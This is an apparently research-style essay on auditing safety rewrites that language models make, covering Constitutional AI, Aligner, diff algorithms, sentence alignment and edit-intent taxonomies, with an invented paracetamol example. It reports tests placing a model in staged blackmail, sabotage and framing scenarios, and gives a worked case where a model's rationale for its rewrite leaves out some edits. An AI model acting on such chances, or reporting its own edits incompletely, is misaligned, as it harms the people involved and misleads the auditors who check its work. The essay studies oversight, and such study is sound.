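# Auditing Safety Rewrites of AI Text with Intent-Labelled Revision Traces

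## What a safety rewrite is and what an auditor needs to know about it

A safety rewrite is a language model's revision of a text to make it less harmful. The original may be the model's own draft answer, another model's answer, or a web page that a developer wants to train on. Some rewrites go into training data, so a later model learns from them. Others are made while a person waits for an answer, and that person usually sees only the rewritten text.

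In both settings, an auditor (a person or program) may check what a rewrite changed and whether the change was acceptable. Reading the two versions side by side is practical for a paragraph but not for the volume of text developers produce. One option is to split the rewrite into separate edits and label each with its apparent purpose, such as grammar, clarity or fact change. Researchers have built such categories, and classifiers (programs that assign them), for revisions to Wikipedia articles and scholarly papers. No known study has run these classifiers on safety rewrites, so any claim about how they would perform there is an extrapolation from human revision, general editing by models, and research on explanations.

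### How models rewrite text for safety

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic described an early procedure for safety rewrites. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would therefore go along with many harmful requests, and sampled its answer to a prompt designed to provoke harmful content. They then appended a fixed instruction to identify what was harmful in the answer, and sampled a critique. Finally, they appended a second fixed instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and sampled a revision. In their worked example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model first recommends an app. In its critique, the model objects that this invades the neighbour's privacy and is possibly illegal. It then revises the answer to advise against the idea and warn of legal trouble. Since the revision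 has the same format as the first answer, the cycle can run again.

Bai and colleagues drew one of 16 written principles at random for each round of revision and collected four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, more than 730,000 rewrites in all. They then trained a fresh model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. They scored the rewrites with preference models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which answer people would choose. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision and helpfulness scores fell. Some of that fall was unavoidable, since an answer that declines to explain how to commit a break-in is less helpful to the person who asked. The score doesn't show how much of the rest came from removing useful content along with the harm. Bai and colleagues kept the critique step partly because it might show the model's reasoning, although some critiques were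 inaccurate.

Anthropic's models still rewrite text in training, though the method has changed a good deal. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new "constitution", a long document describing the values it wants its model Claude to have. The company said Claude uses the document to construct training data, including responses in line with those values. Fortune (2026) described the process as Claude critiquing and revising its own responses.

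A fuller account came in May. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how they built a set of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. The pipeline has six steps:

1. Divide the constitution into smaller sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the user's prompt.
4. Have Claude review and improve that prompt.
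5. Generate a first response, under an added instruction that encourages answers in line with the constitution.
6. Show the whole transcript to a new instance of Claude, together with the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to fit that section as closely as possible.

They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the results and tested it in staged situations that offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Leaving out step 4 made little difference. Leaving out step 6 raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to 19%, which they describe as a nineteenfold difference. (The aim of step 6 is wider than removing harm, so it sits at the edge of the definition of a safety rewrite.)

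A step with that much influence is worth auditing, but the 19% figure measures only its effect on the trained model's behaviour, not the edits themselves. Kutasov and colleagues also print a randomly chosen finished transcript in which a security architect for a power grid asks how much network capacity automated defences should be free to disrupt before a human signs off. Claude declines to recommend a number. The transcript doesn't show whether the draft also declined or named a figure that the rewrite removed.

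Other developers give the job to a separate model. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small corrector that takes the user's question *x* and a larger model's answer *y_o*, and writes a corrected answer *y_c*. Training minimises the average of −log μ(*y_c* | *y_o*, *x*), where μ is the probability that the corrector assigns to the correction in each training example. Ji and colleagues first trained the corrector on examples in which the "correction" was identical to the original answer, so that it learned to copy, and then on real corrections.

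GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections used to train Aligner, human annotators about 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat about 7%. The two models were instructed to make "as few modifications as possible", use no external information, and leave harmless answers alone. Those instructions don't describe Aligner's own corrections, which are often far from minimal. After correction, the average length of Claude 2's answers rose from 26 to 90, and that of Llama2-70B-Chat's answers fell from 286 to 210.

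The printed examples vary just as much. In one, the corrector keeps most of a refusal word for word, drops a remark about offensive language and adds advice on protecting one's finances. In another, a user asks for brothels in Tokyo and GPT-4 refuses in a single line. The corrected answer is a paragraph that brings up sex with minors and with people who do not consent, neither of which the user had mentioned. Ji and colleagues evaluated corrections by having GPT-4 and human annotators compare whole answers. By this measure, the 7-billion-parameter corrector improved harmlessness by 23.8% on average. In a separate experiment, they measured how much a correction changes the original answer, using edit distance divided by the original's length, but this ratio doesn't show what changed.

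Rewriting can start even earlier, with a model's pretraining text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). A Llama model rephrased pages that scored 1 to 3 in a randomly chosen style, such as a podcast script, a textbook chapter or a conversation between parent and child. Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and a further pass turned those dialogues into short educational articles. For the rephrasing, the researchers generally prompted the model to keep the core ideas while making every sentence safe if read alone. Early prompts worked poorly and led the model to skip critical details, so the researchers kept revising them, sometimes by asking GPT-4o what a rephrasing had left out.

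Maini and colleagues print an example in which the original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It identifies the victims as Black and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewrite opens with a child asking about a picture from "a long time ago" of people hanging from trees, and a parent explaining that lynchings were often connected to racism. The printed part of the rewrite omits the year, the town and the victims' race, and adds trees that the original doesn't mention. The two checks that Maini and colleagues ran on their data would not have detected the added trees. They counted harmful phrases, and they measured how often a model trained on the data complied with harmful requests. Adding the rephrased pages lowered that rate from 38.8% to 33.6%.

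*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, September 2026) describes the most recent of these systems. The system attaches a router and six correctors to one base model, each a small set of extra weights that is switched on when needed. After the base model writes an answer, the router checks it for six types of harm (general harm, profanity, sexual content, social bias, unethical behaviour, violence). If the router finds no harm, the answer goes out unchanged. Otherwise, the router assigns it one harm type and the matching corrector rewrites it. The router's choice is already a kind of label, and it is fairly accurate, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) above 80%. But it describes the harm in the whole answer and doesn't show what the corrector did about it.

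Two details of this system make an auditor's work harder. First, the model is prompted to return only the corrected message, so the auditor gets no explanation of the changes. Second, many of the training "corrections" are separate answers rather than edits. Campbell and colleagues took datasets that contain a safe and an unsafe answer to the same question and treated the safe one as the correction of the unsafe one. In one pair, the unsafe answer starts to explain how to manipulate someone, while the "correction" is a friendly offer to help that asks what the user wants to know. Training on such pairs does little to teach a corrector to preserve the original wording.

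Campbell and colleagues had two judge models compare each rewrite with its original on the harm in question. The judges sometimes disagreed. On one test set, the first judge preferred one sexual-content corrector's rewrites 88% of the time, and the second preferred them 56% of the time. Campbell and colleagues also acknowledge that a corrector focused on a single harm might miss other problems, such as an answer that no longer fits the question.

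### The auditor's questions

These evaluations mostly address whether rewriting made answers, or the models trained on them, less harmful on average. An auditor with one particular rewrite to approve or reject needs to know more than that:

- Did the rewrite remove the hazard?
- Did it remove anything else?
- Did it add anything?
- Did any claim become stronger or weaker?

The last question is the easiest to overlook, because a claim can become stronger or weaker while its subject and most of its words stay the same. A short invented example about a common painkiller illustrates all four questions. It is not guidance on taking the drug.

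The original text reads: "Adults can take up to 4 g of paracetamol in 24 hours. Regular heavy drinking may lower the safe dose. It can be taken together with ibuprofen."

A model rewrites it as "Adults should follow the dose on the packet. Regular heavy drinking lowers the safe dose. Speak to a pharmacist if you are unsure."

Asked to account for its changes, the model gives this explanation: "I removed a specific dose and added advice to see a pharmacist."

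| Edit | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| E1, dose removed | can take up to 4 g of paracetamol in 24 hours | should follow the dose on the packet |
| E2, claim strengthened | may lower | lowers |
| E3, sentence deleted | It can be taken together with ibuprofen. | (nothing) |
| E4, sentence added | (nothing) | Speak to a pharmacist if you are unsure. |

The scenario is realistic enough, because the scoring rubric that Maini and colleagues used flags medical advice without a professional endorsement or disclaimer, and a rewriter working to such a rubric might well make E1 and E4. It is debatable whether E1 removes a hazard, since the maximum dose it deletes is also safety information. E1 also deletes the word "paracetamol", so the new text no longer names the drug. E3 removes a permission that some readers could have used. E2 turns a possibility into a certainty, which is a claim the original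 did not make. Somebody might defend that as the cautious choice, but an auditor would want to see the change before deciding.

All four are meaning-changing edits, because each one changes what the text asserts, advises or implies. An edit is one coherent insertion, deletion, replacement or move between two versions of a text. Correcting a misspelt "ibuprofen" would also be an edit, but it wouldn't change the meaning.

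### Three kinds of evidence

An auditor could work from a raw diff, a list of the differences between two versions with no reasons attached. Software produces it by comparing the texts, without help from the rewriting model. For the paracetamol text, the diff would include the change from "may lower" to "lowers" but present it the same way as a corrected comma, so in a long rewrite the auditor would have to find the important changes unaided.

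The model's explanation is a rationale, a free-text account of a rewrite by the model that made it. This one is post-hoc because the model wrote it after the rewrite, whereas the critiques in Constitutional AI came before the revision. A rationale is quick to read, and what the one above says is accurate, but it accounts for only E1 and E4 and omits E2 and E3. Its completeness, the share of the changes it accounts for, is therefore two out of four. An auditor who relied on it would approve the rewrite without learning that the model had stated a claim more strongly and deleted a sentence.

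A labelled trace lists every edit in a rewrite and gives each an intent label, which names the edit's apparent purpose. The labels come from a taxonomy, a fixed set of defined categories. A person, a classifier or the rewriting model itself could assign them. A trace of the paracetamol rewrite might mark E2 as a fact change and E3 as deleted information. An auditor could then skip the grammar edits in a long document and go straight to the changes of fact. But if the trace mislabels E2 as "clarity", an auditor who skips clarity edits will never look at it, and would have been better off with the diff.

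The accuracy of a description matters as well as its coverage, and accuracy can mean two things. A description has text faithfulness if it matches what changed on the page, which the auditor can check by reading both versions. It has process faithfulness if it names what caused the model to make the change, which is much harder to check. For example, the model may have dropped a dose because it judged the figure dangerous or because its training discouraged numbers in medical answers, and the revised text would look the same either way.

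### The argument for labelled traces

The case for auditing safety rewrites with labelled traces depends on six premises. The first five concern whether anyone can produce a sound trace, and the sixth could be false even if the other five are true.

1. **Rewrites divide into edits.** The paracetamol text does so easily. The wifi answer in Constitutional AI is close to a complete replacement, and a web page turned into a conversation between parent and child may have no sentence-by-sentence counterpart in the original.
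2. **The categories fit.** Taxonomies built for people improving an encyclopedia or a research paper would have to separate the changes that matter for safety, such as deleting a dangerous instruction and deleting a harmless permission.
3. **People and classifiers can assign the labels reliably.** Two annotators who look at E2 should choose the same label, and a classifier should choose it too.
4. **The labels are faithful.** At a minimum they must match the change on the page. If an auditor wants to know why the model made an edit, they must also match the cause.
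5. **The trace is complete.** It has to include the small edits and the deletions, since a trace that left out E2 and E3 would have the same gap as the rationale.
6. **The labels help auditors.** People or programs that use a trace should catch more unacceptable changes, or catch them with less effort, than they would with a raw diff or a rationale.

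## How a rewrite is divided into edits, and what a raw diff shows

The first premise in the argument for labelled traces is that a rewrite divides into edits. A program usually divides it in three steps. It splits both versions into sentences (segmentation), matches old sentences to new ones (alignment), and finds the words that differ within each pair (differencing). Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026) note in their survey *Making Revisions Understandable* that errors at any step carry through to the labels. For a text as short as the paracetamol example, a program can skip the first two steps and compare all the words at once.

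### Splitting and matching sentences

Splitting text into sentences is mostly easy, but standard splitters sometimes cut a sentence in two at a decimal point. Ruan, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2024) found this in *Re3*, where they worked with old and new versions of 314 scientific papers. If a revision removed the decimal point, the new sentence stayed whole and was hard to match with the two halves of the old one. The researchers combined two splitters, preferred the result with fewer cuts, and had a linguist correct it. Safety rewrites could run into this problem fairly often, since they may remove details such as "0.5 g".

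To match sentences, Ruan and colleagues first set aside those identical in both versions. For each remaining new sentence, their algorithm looks for the most similar old one, using two measures that compare characters and one that compares meaning. It accepts a candidate that scores above 85 out of 100 on at least one measure and above 40 on all of them. When several candidates tie, it picks the one from the most similar position in the document. Unmatched new sentences count as added, and unmatched old ones count as deleted.

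The algorithm's accuracy was 0.95. Llama2-70B, an open language model given a few worked examples in the prompt, reached 0.97. The algorithm missed 8% of the true pairs, so it reported some revised sentences as a deletion plus an unrelated addition. In the paracetamol text, that error would separate "may lower" from "lowers" and hide that a claim had become stronger. Llama2-70B missed only about 1% of true pairs, but half of its test items were false pairs, so most of its errors must have been matches between sentences that don't correspond. Such an error could pair the ibuprofen sentence with the pharmacist sentence and present a deletion as a rewording. Ruan and colleagues suggest using the algorithm first and passing only the unmatched sentences to the model.

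These figures come from people revising scientific papers, usually lightly. Accuracy can fall even when a tool is moved from one collection of human writing to another. *CASIMIR* (2024) used an alignment tool with a reported accuracy of 99% and measured 89.7% on its own set of paper revisions. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A language model matched an AI-written draft about climate change with the version that experts had edited, and a manual check found no errors. But there people were editing a model's text, while in a safety rewrite the model does the editing.

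### The shortest list of changes

Most differencing programs rely on an idea called the longest common subsequence. A subsequence is what remains of a text after deleting some of its words (or none) and leaving the rest in order. The longest common subsequence of two texts is the longest one that both contain. Every other word in the original counts as deleted, and every other word in the rewrite counts as inserted. If the original has *N* words, the rewrite has *M*, and they share a longest common subsequence of *L* words, the number of single-word changes is

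*D* = *N* + *M* − 2*L*.

A larger *L* means a smaller *D*, so finding the longest common subsequence also gives the shortest list of changes.

Myers (1986), in *An O(ND) Difference Algorithm and Its Variations*, described a fast way to find the shortest list of changes that turns one text into another. The method became the basis of a new version of the Unix program diff. It uses a grid, with the original's words along the top and the rewrite's words down the side. A route runs from the top left corner to the bottom right. A step right deletes a word of the original, and a step down inserts a word of the rewrite. Where the two words are the same, a diagonal step keeps the word and adds no change. Every route corresponds to a list of changes, and the route with the fewest steps right and down gives the shortest list.

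Myers's algorithm finds *D* without filling in the whole grid. It starts at the top left corner with no steps right or down allowed, and moves diagonally for as long as the words match. Then it allows one step right or down, and again moves diagonally while the words match. It keeps raising this limit by one. For each limit, it uses the points recorded for the previous limit to work out the furthest point it can reach on each diagonal. It stops when it first reaches the bottom right corner, and *D* is the limit when it gets there.

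The running time grows in proportion to (*N* + *M*) × *D*, so the algorithm is quick when two texts are similar. Myers had in mind users such as programmers who want to see how they have changed a file, and in those cases *D* is usually small.

For the paracetamol text, counting each full stop as a word, *N* is 30 and *M* is 26. The longest common subsequence has ten words: "Adults", "Regular heavy drinking", "the safe dose" and the three full stops. *D* is therefore 36, made up of 20 deletions and 16 insertions. The full diff looks like this:

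| Kept | Then deleted | Then inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | can take up to 4 g of paracetamol in 24 hours | should follow the dose on the packet |
| . Regular heavy drinking | may lower | lowers |
| the safe dose . | It can be taken together with ibuprofen | Speak to a pharmacist if you are unsure |
| . | (nothing) | (nothing) |

Three rows contain changes, although the earlier list had four edits. The diff shows which words were deleted and inserted, but not whether the third row is one replacement or a deletion (E3) followed by an addition (E4). A program that joins each deletion to the insertion next to it reports three replacements, while one that never joins them reports six changes. The counts of three, four and six are all correct for the same 36 word changes.

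How a rewrite is divided into edits affects the completeness score of the model's rationale. The rationale accounted for two of the four edits, E1 and E4, which gives a score of 50%. If the ibuprofen and pharmacist sentences count as a single replacement, the rationale accounts for two of three edits (67%), and the lost permission to take ibuprofen no longer shows up as an omission. If the rewrite is divided into six changes, the rationale accounts for two of six (33%). The score therefore means little without the rule used to count edits.

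### What a raw diff guarantees and what it lacks

If you apply every deletion and insertion in the table to the original, you get exactly the rewrite. This is true of any correct diff, because Myers defines the list of changes as one that transforms the first text into the second. A raw diff therefore includes every change to the words, regardless of the honesty or skill of the model that did the rewriting, whereas a rationale may leave some out.

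A labelled trace can have the same guarantee if its edits cover everything in the diff. A program can check this by applying the listed edits to the original and comparing the result with the rewrite. If they differ, the trace has left out or misstated a change. The check doesn't test the labels, but it takes little compute and works whether a person, a classifier or the rewriting model produced the trace.

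The guarantee covers only the text that the program compared. If the program strips out formatting or skips some sentences, it will miss changes there. A diff can also meet the guarantee and still be useless, because deleting the whole original and inserting the whole rewrite reproduces the rewrite perfectly.

Even a good diff doesn't show why each change was made or which changes matter most. E2, the strengthened claim, accounts for only 3 of the 36 word changes in the paracetamol example, the fewest of any changed row. *MindCopilot* (2026) similarly criticizes character-level edit distance, a count of the single-character changes between two texts, for giving a factual correction the same weight as a trivial change of letters.

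A word-level diff also handles paraphrase poorly because it matches only identical words. A sentence reworded without a change in meaning looks like a replaced sentence, and "lower" and "lowers" count as different words. If the rewrite had only moved the sentence about drinking to the top, the diff would list nine deletions and nine insertions, and the auditor would have to notice that the words were the same.

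### Matching by meaning

Jiang, Xu and Stevens (2022) addressed part of this problem in *arXivEdits*, a collection of revised scientific papers. They asked annotators to mark the edits in 1,000 pairs of old and new sentences. Each edit should have a clear purpose, and two phrases should be marked as a replacement only if their meanings are related. If the meanings were unrelated, the annotators recorded a separate deletion and insertion.

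By that rule, E1 is one replacement because both phrases tell adults how much to take. E3 and E4 stay separate, though someone could still argue that the advice to ask a pharmacist replaces the ibuprofen sentence. Jiang and colleagues also ran into such cases, finding more than one acceptable list of edits for 16% of the sentence pairs in the part of the collection that they used for development and testing.

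They then trained models to do semantic span alignment, matching words and phrases in the two sentences by meaning. Simple rules turn the matches into edits, treating unmatched old words as deletions, unmatched new words as insertions, and matched words or phrases that differ as replacements. On 200 test pairs, the best version had an F1 score of 88.1, against 75.3 for latexdiff, a standard diff tool for scientific manuscripts. Latexdiff tended to group changes together, and its replacements averaged 4.7 words, while those from span alignment averaged between two and three.

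On the paracetamol text, span alignment would probably match "lower" with "lowers" and record "may" as a deletion. This isolates the word that matters most, which should help an auditor. But it also splits E2 in two, and the change from "lower" to "lowers" looks like a grammar correction on its own, although it was made only because "may" was deleted.

### Putting fragments back together

Tian, Potter and colleagues (September 2026) studied this problem in *From Granular Revision Operations to Meaningful Revision Units*. Their data came from 113 undergraduates who wrote an essay about a pivotal moment in their lives and revised it a month later using AI-generated feedback. A program split each pair of drafts into a sequence of operations that each preserve, insert, delete, replace or move some text. This produced 4,457 operations, only one of them a move, and 4,344 boundaries between adjacent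 operations.

At each boundary, two trained annotators decided whether the operations on either side served a single purpose and so belonged to the same unit. They agreed 94% of the time, and a more experienced annotator settled the disagreements. Only 735 boundaries fell between operations in the same unit.

Tian and colleagues tested two baselines and three model setups on 441 boundaries from twelve of the essays. One baseline labels every boundary "separate". The other, the proximity rule, merges two neighbouring operations whenever both change the text. The model setups were prompted GPT-5.5 and the open model Qwen3-32B, both prompted and fine-tuned (trained further on the task). The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "same unit" and "separate", which gives the rarer label equal weight.

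| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Always "separate" | .452 |
| Proximity rule | .825 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted (best result) | .575 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted (best result) | .633 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned, shown one further operation on each side | .789 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned, shown two further operations on each side | .859 |

The prompted models merged far too many edits. GPT-5.5 found most of the true same-unit boundaries, but at least 70% of the merges it proposed were wrong. When the researchers corrected its answers with a fixed rule about preserved text, its best score rose to .808, still below the proximity rule. Only one fine-tuned model beat the proximity rule, and only by a small margin, finding about 53 of the 77 same-unit boundaries in the test compared with about 46 for the rule.

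The proximity rule may appeal to an auditor on a budget, but it can merge separate edits. In the paracetamol text, it would correctly group the deletion of "may" with the new ending of "lowers", but it would also merge the deletion of the ibuprofen sentence with the addition of the pharmacist sentence, because no unchanged words stand between them. Tian and colleagues scored single boundaries rather than whole units, and they note that one wrong boundary can merge two distinct units. Student essays also differ greatly from safety rewrites, so the ranking of methods might not hold for safety rewrites.

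### When few words survive

All the methods so far assume that much of the old text is still there. That is reasonable for people revising papers. Among papers with two versions, Jiang and colleagues found that the median revision left 81% of the sentences untouched. Models often change far more, even when nobody has asked them to remove harm:

- *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) asked models to edit translations that people had drafted. The models overwrote 87% to 99% of the drafts, while human editors altered 52.2% of the segments.
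- *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) measured how far the vocabulary of revised essays had drifted from the first draft. The average was 0.476 for a model's revisions, while human revisions clustered around 0.2 to 0.3.
- In model rewrites that Kaliutau (2026) made for *Same Change, Different Meaning*, the median overlap in word sequence was 0.19 outside one fixed sentence, compared with 0.28 for the paracetamol text.

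Safety rewrites may be somewhat less drastic, because many start from a model's draft. *ARB* (2026), a collection of texts for testing AI-text detectors, reports an edit distance of 0.602 when a model rewrote human text and 0.348 when it rewrote text that a model had written, where 0 means no change. Rewrites of web pages written by people, like those that Maini and colleagues rephrased for pretraining, would be closer to the higher figure.

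Some safety rewrites deliberately replace the original text, such as the dialogues that Maini and colleagues made from web pages. A diff still reproduces such a rewrite, but it may be little more than one huge deletion and one huge insertion, or many fragments if words like "the" and "of" happen to match. A trace would then have either one label for the whole text or dozens of labels on fragments, and neither would help an auditor much.

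The first premise therefore holds for light corrections and fails for complete replacements, and many rewrites fall between the two. The diff can help to sort them because *D* divided by *N* + *M* gives the share of words that changed (0.64 for the paracetamol text, counting full stops). How large this share can be before the premise fails is an open question.

Numbers can sometimes help align a rewrite with its original when the wording has changed. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) examined 91,953 rewrites of abstracts by 23 model versions. For every version, at least half of the rewrites kept all the numbers in the original, so a program could use them as fixed points for matching passages. However, a safety rewrite may remove these numbers, as E1 does with the dose.

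### Matching claims instead of words

A defender of labelled traces can reply that the units don't have to be strings of words, because a rewrite often keeps the meaning of a text while changing its wording. In *ARB*, the rewrites of human text had a semantic similarity of 0.886 to their originals. One similarity score for a whole text can't show which claim changed, but a program could list the claims in each version and match them.

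Existing methods already do parts of this. *DxHF* (2025) helps people compare texts by using GPT-4 to break each sentence into claims that each contain one piece of information, then linking related claims across the texts. *AtomEval* (2026) similarly evaluates rewrites of claims in fact-checking. It breaks the original and the rewrite into small facts, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any qualifiers, and checks which of the original facts remain. It reports facts that the rewrite added or replaced, and details that it lost, such as dates, quantities and words like "may".

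The closest work to an audit of model rewriting is *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026), in which 12 models revised 77 paragraphs from computer science papers. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, listed the 482 claims in the original paragraphs and recorded whether each rewrite kept, strengthened, weakened, scoped (limited to the tested settings), retracted or dropped them. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra weakened or scoped 38% of the claims and retracted 7.9% when asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, compared with 9% and 0.2% when asked only for polishing.

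These are changes in the strength of claims, which an auditor could easily miss in a diff of a heavily reworded paragraph. The statuses are only fairly reliable. On a sample of 762 claims, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the same status on a second run 87% of the time. Two other models agreed with its first run on 81% and 73% of the claims. Most of the disagreements were over whether a claim had been weakened or retracted.

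On the paracetamol text, this scheme should mark the claims about the 4 g dose and ibuprofen as dropped and the claim about drinking as strengthened. That catches E2 and E3, which the model's rationale omitted. It doesn't catch the new advice to see a pharmacist, because the list contains only claims from the original. Liao and colleagues looked for one kind of addition, unsupported qualifications, by classifying the rewrite's sentences separately. An auditor would need to match claims in both directions, as AtomEval does.

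Claim matching also gives up the reconstruction guarantee, because a rewrite can't be rebuilt from a list of claims. If the model that extracts the claims misses one, no mechanical check will reveal the omission. The extraction instructions can also cause omissions. Liao and colleagues told their model not to list pure descriptions of procedure, which makes sense for a research paper. In a safety rewrite, however, the hazard may be a procedure, such as the steps for making something dangerous, and the same instruction could leave it off the list. To catch omissions, an auditor could keep the raw diff and have a person read any changed words that don't belong to a listed claim.

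## How edit-intent categories from Wikipedia and scholarly writing fit safety edits

The second premise in the argument for labelled traces, that existing categories fit the edits that matter for safety, holds only in part. Researchers designed those categories for improving essays, encyclopedia articles and research papers. The categories separate grammar from content fairly well, but most of them don't distinguish a deleted hazard from a deleted permission. Under one set of annotation rules, deleting a sentence doesn't count as a change of meaning at all.

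### From two kinds of change to 232 categories

The line of taxonomies begins with Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte's 1981 study of how students and expert writers revise. Their scheme, reproduced in Guislain's *Revision* (1988), separates surface changes, which neither add nor remove information, from text-base changes, which do. Surface changes are either formal, such as changes to spelling and punctuation, or paraphrases that preserve the meaning. Text-base changes are classed as microstructure changes if the gist of the text stays the same and as macrostructure changes if it doesn't.

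An auditor could use the first distinction straight away by reading the text-base changes and skimming the rest. The gist test is riskier. Deleting the ibuprofen sentence (E3) would remove a piece of advice but probably leave the gist of the paracetamol text intact, since it would still be about taking a painkiller safely.

Awkwardly, the scheme also lists modality, the grammar of words like "may" and "must", as a formal change alongside spelling. Taken literally, this puts changing "may lower" to "lowers" (E2) in the same class as correcting a typo. More than forty years later, Ruan and colleagues' definition of "grammar" for revisions of scientific papers still includes modality.

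*Identifying Semantic Edit Intentions from Revisions in Wikipedia* (Yang, Halfaker and colleagues, 2017) classifies edits by the reason for them rather than their effect. Yang and colleagues drew up 13 intentions and refined them in discussion with Wikipedia editors. Eight could apply to any writing, and the other five are specific to Wikipedia, such as formatting articles to the site's style or undoing vandalism. Annotators labelled saved revisions, which can contain many edits, and could give one revision several labels. Yang and colleagues chose to label revisions instead of single edits because restructuring an article may take several edits, none of which looks like restructuring by itself.

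Du, Raheja and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text*, wanted labels that would work across fields. Their collection, IteraTeR, covers Wikipedia articles, news stories and abstracts of scientific papers, and uses six labels. Four are for edits that preserve meaning, because Du and colleagues were mainly interested in writing quality. One covers all changes of meaning, and one covers everything else. An auditor would want one label for polishing and several for changes of meaning.

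Ruan and colleagues' 2024 taxonomy comes closer to that. It divides changes of meaning into changes to facts or evidence and changes to the authors' claims. It also records the action (such as add, delete, modify or merge) separately from the intent.

These are the definitions that matter most for safety edits, in shortened form:

| Taxonomy | Label | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Copy editing | Rephrase, or improve grammar, spelling, tone or punctuation |
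| | Elaboration | Add substantial new content |
| | Fact update | Update numbers, dates and the like from newly available information |
| | Point of view | Use a neutral, encyclopedic tone, remove bias, apply due weight |
| | Simplification | Reduce complexity or breadth, possibly removing information |
| | Verification | Add or change references, or remove unverified text |
| | Vandalism | Deliberately try to damage the article |
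| Du and colleagues | Coherence | Make the text more logically linked and consistent |
| | Clarity | Make the text more formal, concise, readable and understandable |
| | Style | Convey the writer's preferences, including tone and emotion |
| | Meaning-changed | Update or add information |
| Ruan and colleagues | Grammar | Correct errors of language, including tense and modality |
| | Clarity | Improve wording or format without changing the meaning, or amplify the meaning |
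| | Fact/evidence | Add, extend, check or update facts, or delete or modify erroneous or irrelevant ones |
| | Claim | Add, change or delete the authors' claims, opinions or ideas |

*UNIT* (Lan, Aljebreen and Dragut, 2025) merges 24 of the many existing edit-intent taxonomies, which have 232 categories in all. It matches categories by name, definition and example, and groups the matches into 31 clusters. The merged taxonomy has 24 intentions and 13 finer categories. Its top level separates edits that change the meaning from those that don't, and has further headings for particular fields, such as journalism and source code.

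Merging the older taxonomies showed that their labels do not match well. Only 58.6% of the categories had both a definition and an example. "Clarification" in the Wikipedia taxonomy means explaining an existing fact, for instance by giving an example, while "clarity" in IteraTeR means tidier wording. The Wikipedia label "copy editing" overlaps with categories in four other taxonomies, including the category "point of view change". An auditor would therefore need to know which taxonomy a trace uses before relying on its labels.

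The 24 taxonomies cover essays, papers, Wikipedia, news and the how-to site wikiHow, but none deals with rewriting for safety. Lan and colleagues have not yet tested UNIT on new kinds of text, such as legal documents.

### What "intent" means when a model did the editing

Most of these definitions assume that the editor is a person. Du and colleagues define an edit's intention as the editor's goal in making it, and the 2026 survey by Lan and colleagues uses nearly the same definition. Yang and colleagues hoped to connect revisions to "what happens in the mind of the revising author".

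Such a label, applied literally to a safety rewrite, would be a claim about the model's mental state. To defend it, an auditor would have to show that the model had a separate goal for each edit and identify that goal. Comparing two versions of a text can't show either.

Yang and colleagues' annotators had to infer the purpose of each edit from a display of the differences between two versions. Wikipedia editors often leave a comment with a revision, but Yang and colleagues warn that editors may skip the comment, mention only one of several purposes or describe the change wrongly. A model's rationale is the nearest equivalent to these comments and can have the same faults.

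An auditor could instead treat the developer's instruction as the intent, which has the advantage of being on record. In Constitutional AI, for example, a written instruction to remove harmful content preceded every revision. But a single instruction covers the whole rewrite, so every edit would get the same label, including edits the instruction doesn't explain. Nobody would have asked for a stronger claim about drinking in the paracetamol text, for instance. The harm type that Campbell and colleagues' router assigns has the same limitation.

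A third option is to label the function that a reader would infer from the two versions, such as removing a dose or adding a referral. Readers who disagree about a label can point to the words. Annotators have been producing this kind of label in practice, however their guidelines define intention. It suits an audit best, so an intent label here names only the *apparent* purpose of an edit. Such a label can have text faithfulness, but process faithfulness would need other evidence.

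Functional labels don't record an editor's motive. Yang and colleagues observe that deleting a sentence may simplify a paragraph or maliciously damage it, and that a list of insertions and deletions looks the same in both cases. They introduced intentions partly to tell such cases apart. Motive matters on Wikipedia because a vandal and a clumsy newcomer call for different responses, and their classifier could draw on clues from outside the text, such as whether the editor had an account and for how long. A rewriting model has no such history. If it deletes a useful warning, an auditor can tell from the two versions that the warning is gone, but not whether the deletion was accidental or malicious.

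An auditor can't infer from the label "simplification" that a deletion was a good idea, even when nobody doubts the motive. Yang and colleagues ran their classifier on about 1.6 million revisions to some 150,000 Wikipedia articles and compared the mix of intentions with changes in each article's quality rating. Articles with a larger share of simplification tended to decline slightly in quality, after controlling for factors such as the article's earlier rating and the number of edits. The pattern was more favourable for articles that were already good. This doesn't prove that simplifying caused the decline, but it's a reason to read deletions even when their label sounds harmless.

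### The paracetamol edits under three taxonomies

The labels for the paracetamol rewrite depend heavily on the choice of taxonomy. The table gives the labels that the definitions and annotation rules seem to support. Trained annotators have not labelled this invented text, and some might choose differently.

| Edit | Yang and colleagues | Du and colleagues | Ruan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
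| E1, dose removed | Simplification, verification or elaboration | Meaning-changed | Fact/evidence or claim |
| E2, claim strengthened | Copy editing, for want of anything better | Clarity, style or meaning-changed | Claim or grammar |
| E3, sentence deleted | Simplification | Coherence | Fact/evidence or claim |
| E4, sentence added | Elaboration | Meaning-changed | Claim |

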